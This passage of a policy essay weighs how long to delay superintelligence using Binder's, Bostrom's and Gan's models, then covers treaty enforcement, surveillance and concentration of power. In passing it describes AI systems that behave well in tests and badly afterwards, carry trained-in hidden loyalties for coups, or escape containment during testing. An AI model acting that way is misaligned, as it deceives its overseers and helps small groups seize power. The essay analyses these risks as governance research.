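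Druzin and colleagues also reply to the charge of paralysis by distinguishing the cost-effective measures that the Rio Declaration calls for from measures that pass a cost–benefit test. A cost-effective measure is the cheapest way to reach a given level of safety, whether or not that level is worth the cost. They add that Sunstein, in his later book *Laws of Fear* (2005), allows an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks of unknown probability. Critics who cite Sunstein against all precaution for AI have therefore misread him.

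They are right about that, but cost-effectiveness does not rebut his original argument. A government that looks for the cheapest way to prevent loss of control still does not know what to do if that way creates a serious danger of its own. A duty of due diligence would oblige governments to investigate the risk and work together on it, but it would not determine whether they should choose a licensing system, a compute cap or a complete halt.

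The right to life has the same difficulty, because people can die from either choice. Druzin and colleagues themselves mention that a UNESCO recommendation encourages states to use AI to improve health and protect the right to life. A patient whose treatment an AI treaty delayed could also invoke that right, and the strength of the claim would depend on how long the delay lasted and how many people died because of it.

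## What delay costs and how long waiting is worth it

About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, cites the daily figure to show that a world without superintelligence is not safe either. If superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, a treaty that delayed it by a year would mean that many of those deaths continued for another year. But researchers would also have another year to make its arrival less dangerous.

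Philosophers and economists have built simple models to estimate how long it is worth delaying AI to make it safer. Their answers range from no delay to several decades, depending mostly on how fast they expect safety research to lower the risk and whether they count future generations or only people alive today.

### What continues during a delay

The 62 million deaths are an upper limit on the deaths a year's delay could cause, because a treaty would add only those that the postponed AI would have prevented. Existing AI or ordinary medical research might save some of those patients anyway. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, since new medicines must pass clinical trials and then be distributed worldwide. Such lags would not reduce the number of deaths caused by delay, though. If superintelligence would eventually halve annual deaths, launching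 it a year later would result in about 31 million more deaths, whether the halving takes two years or twenty.

The world has about eight billion people, so cutting the chance of human extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. About 60 million people die each year. Even if superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, a year of delay saves lives overall if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. This comparison favors speed because it counts a death at 85 the same as a death at 5, which makes sense only if superintelligence would have restored the 85-year-old to youth.

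Delay also prolongs the world's exposure to war, pandemics and other threats that superintelligence might help to control. Estimates of this state risk differ widely. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000 per century from all natural causes and about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. It estimates that a year's delay would cut the risk from AI by about 1 per cent, which far outweighs a year's exposure to those other dangers. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, uses 0.1 per cent a year, or roughly 10 per cent a century. His figure covers engineered pandemics as well as nuclear war, which probably explains much of the gap.

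### Whether faster growth shortens the danger

In a 2020 paper, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", able to build technologies that might destroy it but not yet rich enough to be willing to spend much on safety. He argued that faster growth would raise the risk at first but improve the chance of survival in the long run, and that even a short period of stagnation could do lasting damage.

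*Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024) traces this result to two effects, one of which is that faster growth reduces the time spent at each level of technology. If a dangerous stage of development carries a 0.2 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe, getting through it in fifty years instead of a hundred cuts the total risk from about 18 to about 10 per cent.

The other effect comes from wealth. As a society gets richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to it and it has a more valuable future to lose, so it gives up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk then first rises with technology and later falls. Aschenbrenner and Trammell call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the inverted U that some economists see in pollution as countries grow richer.

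Both effects concern state risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, a talk to economists, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) treat transition risk separately, and there the case for speed is weaker. A passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) distinguishes two possibilities. If a dangerous experiment is equally risky whenever someone runs it, running it sooner leaves total risk unchanged. But if doubling the pace of experiments more than doubles the yearly danger, faster growth adds risk. The safest growth rate is then finite, but it stays above zero as long as any state risk remains. According to the abstract of the December 2025 version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), this rate "may easily be high".

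AI development is probably one of the experiments that become more dangerous when people hurry, because developers who move faster have less time to test each system before building the next. Aschenbrenner and Trammell also allow that sufficiently bad policy could reverse their result, and a race in which every developer neglects safety would be one example. Their model is a good argument against permanent technological stagnation, but a much weaker one against a temporary limit on the most advanced AI, which would target transition risk and leave most of the economy free to grow.

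### Binder's rule for when to launch

Damon Binder's model of 2021 leaves growth out and asks only when to launch. Civilisation faces a background hazard *r*, the yearly chance that something other than superintelligence destroys it. A launch in year *t* fails with probability *x*(*t*), which declines as safety research advances. A launch that succeeds removes the background hazard. Reaching a good future requires surviving until the launch and then surviving the launch itself:

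> Chance of a good future = chance of surviving to year *t* × (1 − *x*(*t*))

Each further year of waiting shrinks the first factor by the proportion *r* and increases the second. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as the chance of a successful launch grows, in proportion to its present size, faster than *r*. If the risk of failure falls at a steady rate *k*, the chance of success gains *kx* a year, and its proportional growth is *kx* ÷ (1 − *x*). Setting that equal to *r* gives the level of risk at which to launch:

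> *x* = *r* ÷ (*r* + *k*)

Suppose the risk of failure is 20 per cent today and falls by 10 per cent a year. With a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, the threshold at which waiting stops being worthwhile is 0.001 ÷ 0.101, or about 1 per cent, and the risk takes about 30 years to reach it. Waiting that long raises the chance of a good future from 80 to about 96 per cent. If the background hazard is 1 per cent a year, the threshold rises to about 9 per cent and the wait shortens to about 8 years. The chance of a good future then rises only from 80 to 84 per cent, because the world is more dangerous in the meantime.

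The starting risk affects how long the wait lasts but not the threshold, the level of risk at which the wait should end. The threshold is above zero whenever there is some background hazard, so a treaty that lifted its restrictions only on proof of safety would keep them too long. If safety research makes almost no progress, *k* is close to zero and the threshold is close to 100 per cent. A civilisation facing a constant hazard will eventually perish if it does nothing, so even a very bad gamble becomes its best chance.

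A government that expects to lose a war would estimate its own background hazard as much higher than humanity's. If it uses 1 per cent where the figure for humanity is 0.1 per cent, it will launch an AI system at a risk of 9 per cent, when everyone else would want it to wait until the risk fell to 1 per cent. Better safety techniques could then do harm, because a government that would have held back at a risk of 15 per cent will launch if they reduce the risk to 8 per cent.

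The 30-year wait is only a rough guide because it assumes that safety research improves at the same rate for three decades, which is unlikely if researchers solve the easiest problems first. It also assumes one decision-maker who can start and stop at will.

### Bostrom's surgery analogy

Bostrom applies a similar model to the lives of individuals. He compares the decision to build superintelligence to that of a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which some opponents of superintelligence have used. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but without it the disease will do so before long. The patient may also gain from waiting for a more skilful surgeon, but each day of waiting carries a small risk of death.

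His analysis is person-affecting, meaning that it considers only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence succeeds, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With *x* as the chance of failure, an immediate launch increases life expectancy when:

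> (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If life after superintelligence were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6 per cent. The result depends heavily on radical life extension. If success raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the limit would fall to 33.3 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure is easy to misuse, because the condition only compares launching now with never launching. Someone who accepts it may still do much better by waiting. Bostrom therefore adds time to the model, and his rule for when to stop waiting has almost the same form as Binder's. With *m*₀ as the yearly chance of death before a launch and *m*₁ as the chance afterwards, people should launch when the risk of failure has fallen to:

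> *x* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *k*)

Since *m*₁ is tiny, this is close to Binder's formula with a background hazard of 2.5 per cent, the death rate that corresponds to 40 years of remaining life. That is 25 times the 0.1 per cent used above for the hazard to civilisation. For an initial risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is about eight months instead of thirty years.

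The waiting times below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The columns show the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and the rows show how fast safety research reduces that chance.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
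| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

In Bostrom's model, long waits are best only when the initial risk is high and safety research is neither very fast nor very slow. Fast research removes most of the risk within a few years, and if research is slow, the deaths during a long wait outweigh the safety gained. In the top row, where nothing can reduce the risk, launching at once is best even if the risk is 95 per cent, because a 5 per cent chance of 1,400 years of life is worth 70 years on average, more than the 40 expected without a launch.

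### What changes the length of the wait

Bostrom then changes his assumptions about what people value. He first discounts the future by 3 per cent a year, so that a year of life counts for less the later it comes. He then assumes that life after superintelligence is twice as good as life today. Finally, he adds risk aversion, since few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it, and the risk falls by 10 per cent a year in every row.

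| Assumption added | Wait if initial risk is 20% | Wait if initial risk is 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life twice as good after success | None | 6.7 years |
| Moderate risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it shrinks the value of the extra centuries but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon. If life after a launch were much better than life today, discounting would shorten the wait, since impatient people would want the better life sooner. Even with moderate risk aversion, the "optimal" policy for people who start from a 50 per cent risk is to launch when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to 20.6 per cent.

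Risk aversion matters more when the expected benefit is wealth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how much extinction risk a planner should accept in return for faster growth in consumption. The answer depends on θ, a measure of risk aversion. If θ is above one, the benefit of extra consumption approaches a ceiling, so the planner accepts very little risk however much growth speeds up. The planner accepts far more risk when θ is one or less. Bostrom reports a similar result from the economist Charles Jones, who also found that people should accept much greater risk if AI lowers death rates as well as raising incomes. The strongest case for speed is therefore medical, and a treaty that slowed superintelligence but not medical AI would give up less of the benefit of speed than one that slowed both.

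Bostrom's assumption of a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year is more doubtful than his extensions allow for. According to Carlsmith, only about 0.75 per cent of the population dies each year, because most people now alive are decades from the age at which they are likely to die. Using that rate in Bostrom's formula lengthens the wait in the 20 per cent case from eight months to about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, since today's population will die at a faster rate as it ages, but several years is closer to the truth than eight months.

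The other assumption is the 1,400-year lifespan. If success raised remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the same formula would again give a wait of almost 11 years, even at the 2.5 per cent death rate. Bostrom calls his assumption conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents or copy minds into computers. It is conservative if superintelligence can do nearly anything physics allows, but less so for someone who doubts that medicine can stop ageing, which nobody has yet shown to be possible in humans.

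If anti-ageing treatments arrived before superintelligence, it could be worth waiting much longer, because fewer people would die in the meantime. In one variation of Bostrom's model, where death rates fall to 1 in 1,400 a year before the launch and the discount rate is 1.5 per cent, the best pause for an initial risk of 80 per cent is about 22 years. If near-superintelligent AI instead made the world more dangerous and doubled the death rate, the best pauses would be shorter.

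### Pausing late or early

A constant rate of safety progress is unrealistic, because researchers can learn things from a finished system that they cannot learn from its predecessors. Bostrom's multiphase model allows for this by dividing the future at the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he does not distinguish sharply from superintelligence. Before AGI arrives, researchers can study only weaker systems, and safety improves at a moderate rate. Afterwards, they can test the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work.

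In his main scenarios, risk falls by 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI arrives, 25 per cent a year for the next year, 5 or 10 per cent a year for the following five years, and 2 per cent a year after that. The first two phases together cut the risk by nearly half. If AGI is five years away and an initial risk of 50 per cent falls by 5 per cent a year until then, the risk will be about 39 per cent when AGI arrives, 27 per cent after the first phase and 20 per cent after the second. At that point, 1.3 years into the pause, further waiting is no longer worthwhile.

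Most of the best pauses in these scenarios last between a few months and a few years, and many end exactly when a burst of progress ends. Bostrom also asks what people should do if they could speed up the years before AGI, and sums up his answer as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the same example, they should skip those five years and then pause for 1.3 years. This would raise the risk at launch from about 20 to 26 per cent, but it would avoid five years of ordinary deaths.

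The fixed schedule is a simplification. In another version, researchers test the system repeatedly during the pause. A dangerous system is more likely to fail a test, so people wait longer after failures and launch sooner after passes. Testing improved the expected result in all eight of his scenarios, by 0.06 to 3.6 per cent. In one scenario it shortened the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, while in another it lengthened the wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cut the risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. If governments would act on the test results, this favours a treaty that sets conditions for ending or extending the pause over one that sets a fixed end date.

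The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, reaches a different conclusion about when to pause. Bostrom's catastrophe can happen only at the launch. In Gan's model, there is danger throughout the climb to superintelligence, both from operating the current system and from each step to a stronger one. The value of a month's pause is then:

> Value = (knowledge gained in the month × danger still ahead) − danger of keeping the current system running

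At the start of Gan's main scenario, the danger ahead amounts to a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, or 1.386 in the model's units. Pausing for a month of ordinary safety research removes about 8.6 per cent of that danger, or 0.119, while the current system adds only 0.002 over the month, so the pause is well worth it. By month 16 of an 18-month climb, the current system is much more dangerous and little of the climb remains to be made safer, so a month's pause does more harm than good.

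Gan finds that an immediate 12-month pause, with computing power moved from capability research to safety research, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent, and that no later start does better. A late pause is clearly better only if safety research becomes three times as productive as capabilities rise and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless for later systems. The best start is then around month nine, which leaves a 27 per cent risk, compared with 30 per cent for an immediate pause.

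The disagreement is mainly about whether people can safely study a nearly finished superintelligence. If they can contain it, Bostrom is right that the late months are the most valuable. If it can escape or cause serious harm during testing, a treaty should start the pause earlier. In Gan's figures, an early pause also seems safer, because it loses little when a later one would have been best. But the scenario draws on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It also covers only the last 18 months before AI surpasses top experts, so it does not support pausing many years in advance.

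### Whose lives count

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticizes Bostrom's paper for considering only people now alive. He finds this especially odd from a philosopher whose earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future matters greatly. In 2003 Bostrom argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made human extinction less likely.

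Bostrom's model leaves out future people, and he notes that its probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A 20 per cent chance that everyone dies is therefore exactly as bad, in this model, as the certain death of one person in five. Anyone who cares about later generations will think the risk of extinction is much worse, since if only one in five died, the survivors could still have children and rebuild.

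Philosophers disagree about how much those generations should count. On a narrow person-affecting view, an act is bad only if it is bad for someone, and people whom extinction prevents from existing are not worse off. The usual objection is the non-identity problem. Elliott explains in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* that such a view seems to permit creating a person with a barely good life instead of a different person with a wonderful one, since neither choice makes anyone worse off. A growing number of philosophers accept that implication, and others have devised wider views that avoid it, but Elliott uses the same problem to pose a further dilemma for person-affecting views.

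Governments can agree on a treaty before philosophers settle how much future generations count. A government that gives them even moderate weight has a strong reason to use a threshold well below Bostrom's, because so many people might live in the future. His shortest waits follow only if those people count for almost nothing.

Häggström's objection about preferences rests only on what people alive today want. They want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves, and many want humanity to continue. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey. Bostrom does consider that people care about one another, but he argues that the effects roughly cancel, since grandparents would accept delay for their grandchildren's sake and the young would accept haste for their grandparents'. His argument covers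 affection between living people but not their wish for humanity to still exist in 500 years.

The surgery analogy also leaves out consent. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but a company that launches superintelligence imposes the risk on eight billion people, many of them young and healthy. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom does not discuss consent, but he shows why people would disagree about when to launch. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so on narrow self-interest they should prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable would. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually shorten the best delay.

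The best delay becomes much longer if one thinks that a life of about seventy years is already full and that more years add little. On that view, the young have the most to lose from a failed launch. Bostrom rejects the view because it reflects the poor health that now comes with age. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

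Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work and writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He also warns that real pauses could backfire in many ways or become permanent. Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown reckless conclusions that readers will take as advice. The restriction is stated prominently, in both the subtitle and the abstract, but the slogan about harbours reads like a recommendation. A politician who quotes the 97 per cent figure without its assumptions would be misusing the paper.

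### Several years or several decades

Carlsmith sets an individual's yearly background risk of death at 0.75 per cent, based on about 60 million deaths among eight billion people, and civilisation's yearly background risk of existential catastrophe at 0.1 per cent. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks researchers could quite easily achieve this each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades. He also calls it a "morally glaring omission" to ignore future people. He concludes that at least a few years of delay would probably be worthwhile, and potentially quite a bit more.

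Binder's rule allows a direct comparison of these positions. The table assumes an initial risk of 20 per cent and shows how long it is best to wait for three background hazards and three rates of safety progress. Binder's *k* is a continuous rate, so a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year has a *k* of 0.105, slightly more than the round 0.1 used above. A risk that halves every year has a *k* of 0.69.

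| Background hazard | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% (Carlsmith's existential risk) | 79 years | 29 years | 7 years |
| 0.75% (Carlsmith's yearly deaths) | None | 10 years | 4 years |
| 2.5% (Bostrom's death rate) | None | 5 months | 2.5 years |

When safety research is fast, all three hazards justify a delay of more than two years, and the moral dispute affects only how many more years to wait. When it is slow, the dispute determines whether to wait at all. Someone who counts only present lives would launch at once, while someone concerned with humanity's survival might wait for most of a century. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. Governments negotiating a treaty would therefore be guessing at the most important number, and evidence about it would help them more than agreement about population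 ethics.

The initial risk matters too. If it were 1 per cent and fell by 10 per cent a year, the first year of delay would remove only 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would roughly offset the danger that waiting poses to humanity's survival, but would be far too small to offset the danger to people now alive. At some point the risk from AI falls too slowly to justify the dangers of waiting. Carlsmith accordingly criticises advocates of restraint who would maintain it even when the risk is 1 per cent or less, or until there is a formal proof of safety.

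In his own estimate, he most doubts the assumption that the background risk will stay at 0.1 per cent. AI could make biological weapons easier to create before defences catch up, so the world would become more dangerous during a pause. Less advanced AI tools might also reduce the background risk, which would make waiting less dangerous. Superintelligence might take some years to remove the other threats, in which case launching early would gain less than these models assume.

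All these estimates are for an ideal delay, which covers every developer, ends when it should and has no side effects beyond slower AI. Carlsmith thinks the most important questions are ones this ideal leaves out. One of his main worries is that international restraint would concentrate power among those who enforce it.

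## Enforcement and the concentration of power

An international limit on AI needs a way to detect and stop violations, and whoever can do that gains power over everyone who develops or uses the technology. How much power they gain depends on what they have to monitor, for how long, and whether they also decide who may build the most advanced systems.

### From counting chips to owning the technology

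Enforcement would probably start with chips. Carlsmith points out that the supply of the most advanced chips depends on a few companies, such as the Dutch machine maker ASML and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The largest training runs also need expensive data centres that use a lot of electricity. Inspectors could track chips from the factory to the data centre and check how many work together on one task.

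Nuclear inspectors have an easier job than AI inspectors would. Uranium has few large-scale uses besides weapons and electricity, so an inspector can account for it without finding out what people do with the electricity. The same AI chips can serve a hospital or train a forbidden model, and inspectors may need to know something about what customers are computing to tell the difference. Even mild enforcement could therefore expose private business to inspectors.

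Chip counts also become less informative over time, because developers keep getting the same performance from less computing power. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the amount needed halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leaders' computing power would catch up with leaders who had paused in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. Progress would probably slow during a pause, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but AI that does research could speed it up again. The treaty's members would have to either restrict the research itself or keep lowering the cap, which would bring ever smaller data centres under inspection.

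Research is much harder to police than chips, because a better training method can start as a few pages of mathematics. To be confident that nobody was working on one, governments would have to watch scientists as well as buildings. Carlsmith thinks this surveillance would be much scarier than monitoring chips. He expects a large coalition could rely on monitoring chips alone for at least a few years. A pause of two or three years might therefore not require policing research, but the waits of about thirty years that Binder's rule sometimes recommends probably would.

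Someone has to act on the violations that inspectors find. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no effective means of verification. A state that wanted to leave an AI treaty could expel the inspectors and rebuild its data centres. Carlsmith thinks enforcing the agreement may require the threat of cyberattacks or air strikes. Members could put approved data centres in places that would be easy to attack if cooperation broke down. A body that could enforce a treaty this way against a great power would have more coercive power than any international organisation has today.

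Enforcers might also want advanced AI of their own, to analyse what inspectors collect or to stay stronger than a state that cheats. If the treaty forbids everyone else from having such systems, the enforcers become the only legal owners.

### Approving a technology without owning it

Restraint within one country need not go that far. A company that wants to train a more powerful model can send a government agency a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system will be safe enough. The agency may read the company's trade secrets, but it does not compete with the company and has rules against leaking them. Carlsmith compares this with the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft without building any, and the Food and Drug Administration, which approves drugs without making them. Several companies can keep competing, and the regulator never controls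 the AI. The regulator can still abuse its power to refuse approval, but governments already have that power over many technologies.

Rival states have no neutral third party to play this role. Suppose the United States wants an international agency that employs Chinese staff to approve a new AI system. If the safety case describes how the system works, American officials will assume that the description reaches Beijing immediately. They will also worry that China is running a secret project on chips the inspectors missed, and that every disclosure would help that project. Chinese officials would have the same worries about the United States.

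States could respond by sharing their secrets openly, but the leading country would then give up its advantage, and there would be little reason to keep the projects separate. They could instead approve nothing, which leaves nobody in control of superintelligence but provides no way to proceed once it is safe to do so. Or one coalition could stay ahead, approve its own systems and forbid everyone else's. It would then be approving systems it owns. This last option worries Carlsmith most, even if the coalition is democratic. He also mentions AI-assisted verification and more neutral evaluators as possible solutions, but nobody has shown that they would satisfy rival security services.

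The difficulty depends on how much an evaluator needs to see. If testing a finished model's behaviour were enough, a state could submit the model without revealing how it was made. But a superintelligent system might behave well in tests and badly afterwards, so evaluators would probably want to examine the training process too. As it becomes harder to establish that a system is safe, the approval process exposes more secrets and the pressure towards a single project grows.

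### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argues more generally that survival may require unprecedented powers of enforcement. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

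His main example is an imaginary history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In reality, an atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. If bombs had been easy to make, deterrence would not have been enough, because among millions of people, some would have destroyed a city out of hatred or delusion, or to see what would happen.

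The hypothesis states that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
- No mechanism reliably solves coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
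- People and governments have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what near-perfect policing might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, and AI analyses encrypted recordings from its cameras and microphones. If the software detects suspicious activity, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can call the wearer or send the police. He calculates that monitoring the whole world this way would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of global economic output.

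Surveillance of this kind suits a danger that any individual could cause. A second kind of danger arises when a few powerful states have strong incentives to do something destructive, and for this Bostrom proposes a global institution able to compel them to refrain. Tighter domestic surveillance might increase this danger, since modern states' control over their populations helped them fight the bloodiest wars in history. He includes a race to superintelligence in this second category because the leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

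On that view, an AI treaty needs power over governments and large companies, but it does not need to make people wear cameras. This would change if better methods let a small group build superintelligence on ordinary computers, because AI would then resemble the easy bombs. A treaty might prevent this by slowing research, but if it failed, its members would face pressure to monitor individuals.

Bostrom doubts that states could safely wait until a black ball appears before building the means to contain it, because a worldwide surveillance system would take many years to build and the warning might come only days or hours in advance. Governments could instead build the system early and leave it mostly unused, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He accepts that this carries a risk even if nobody intends to activate the system. Requiring several independent parties to agree before it operates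 could reduce that risk. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one during a crisis.

The paper does not recommend building any of this. Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks, which he considers well known, and gives "no judgment about the overall balance". He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. *Vulnerable world hypothesis* summarises Hanson (2018) as doubting that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warning against relying too much on governance.

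Bostrom's argument also doesn't depend on who does the enforcing. Under his hypothesis, a single superpower strong enough to impose rules on everyone else in an emergency would be sufficient. Whether people could ever remove such a ruler is a separate question that matters at least as much.

### Why a world government might never fall

The economist Bryan Caplan examined that question in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. The totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century killed more than 100 million civilians, but the main ones did not last long. Caplan asked whether their short duration was inevitable or a matter of luck.

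Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war, and Caplan sees no sign that the regime would otherwise have collapsed while Hitler lived. The Soviet Union and Maoist China changed when new leaders took over. He rejects the idea that economic failure forced them to change, because both regimes were very secure when they were starving millions of people. Later leaders were less willing to accept such suffering, partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

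A regime can keep its future leaders from comparing it with freer neighbours by isolating itself, as North Korea has done. But isolation also cuts it off from new ideas, so it falls behind its rivals and may eventually become too weak to resist them. A world government would not face this dilemma, because there would be no freer neighbours to compare it with and no rivals to fall behind. Its subjects would also have nowhere else to go, which the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* puts first among the dangers of such a government.

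Caplan thinks better surveillance of the public would do little to prolong totalitarian rule, because fear already kept the public obedient in past regimes. He worries more about technology that could identify secret doubters within the ruling party, who did threaten those regimes, or that could keep an ageing dictator alive. Advanced AI might help with both.

He estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 per cent if it falls to one.

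An AI treaty would not abolish any countries, so Caplan's highest figure does not apply to it directly. But he argues that a strong global agency could grow into a government. An environmental agency with enough power to achieve its goals would end up running much of its members' domestic policy, and the same could be true of an AI agency once most industries depend on AI. If, for illustration, a treaty raised the chance of a single world government by four percentage points, Caplan's figures imply that the chance of lasting totalitarianism would rise by about one point. If the treaty also cut the chance of human extinction by five points, it would still be worthwhile unless lasting totalitarianism were more than five times as bad as extinction. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

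Caplan's probabilities are guesses based on very few cases, as he acknowledges, and the collapse of the Soviet bloc counts as roughly one case. International agencies do not usually grow into governments. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites for decades without becoming one, though it has never been able to compel a great power. Caplan's account of how regimes survive is more useful than his numbers, because it shows that a treaty should preserve independent countries that people can compare with one another and move to.

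He also raises a concern that applies even to a much weaker body. People in totalitarian states were afraid to report bad news, which helps explain why Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade. An AI authority that punished dissent might miss early signs that it was losing control of its own systems, in which case concentrated power would increase the danger the treaty was supposed to reduce.

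Caplan accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed, but he thinks people have usually exaggerated the need for drastic action. Bostrom suggested to him in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, but that it might later become totalitarian, with no free countries left outside it. In a 2006 paper, Bostrom had described a less democratic route to world government, in which one country uses a breakthrough in a technology such as AI to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan found it highly implausible that any country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough. If he is wrong, choosing not to create a world authority would not remove the danger, because the winner of a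 technology race could impose one by force.

### How a race concentrates power

Those who want the United States to race for superintelligence usually assume that its first owner would gain a decisive military advantage over everyone else. Katzke and Futerman (2024) do not dispute this in *The Manhattan Trap*, but argue that if it is true, racing is likely to destroy what the racers want to protect.

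A country that tried to win would face three dangers in turn. Its rivals might attack its data centres before it finished building its AI system, because a system that could disable their nuclear weapons would threaten their survival. If it finished, it might lose control of the system, especially since a decisive lead implies very rapid progress, with little time for safety work. If it kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that their country had over foreign armies. This would make a coup much easier, and democracy would depend on those people's goodwill.

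The race makes this outcome more likely because the project would have to move quickly and in secret, leaving legislators and the public little opportunity to supervise it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a well-designed system, like a soldier who refuses illegal orders, would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. Nobody yet knows how to ensure this, and a race leaves less time to work it out.

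Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* how a small group might use AI to seize power. Until now, a coup has needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, or at least not to resist, and their ability to refuse has protected many countries. AI that can do their jobs would remove this protection. A head of state could replace troops and civil servants with systems that obey no one else. A developer could train a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later adopts. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

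No such coup has happened, and the argument depends on AI becoming able to replace most of the people who run a state. But the managers of a treaty's only approved project could use all three methods, as could the winner of a race. A race leaves less time for outside checks, which makes hidden loyalties harder to catch, while a treaty with a single approved project gives that project exclusive access by law.

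Katzke and Futerman also think a treaty could work with much less coercion than Carlsmith fears. They model the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but prefers to race if the other races. In their example, both states get 10 points if they both hold back and 1 if they both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Let *p* be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is then the better choice when:

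> 10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*)

This is true whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent. A state would therefore need only slight confidence in its rival, and inspections could be far from perfect. If mutual restraint were worth 3 points instead of 10, the state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident.

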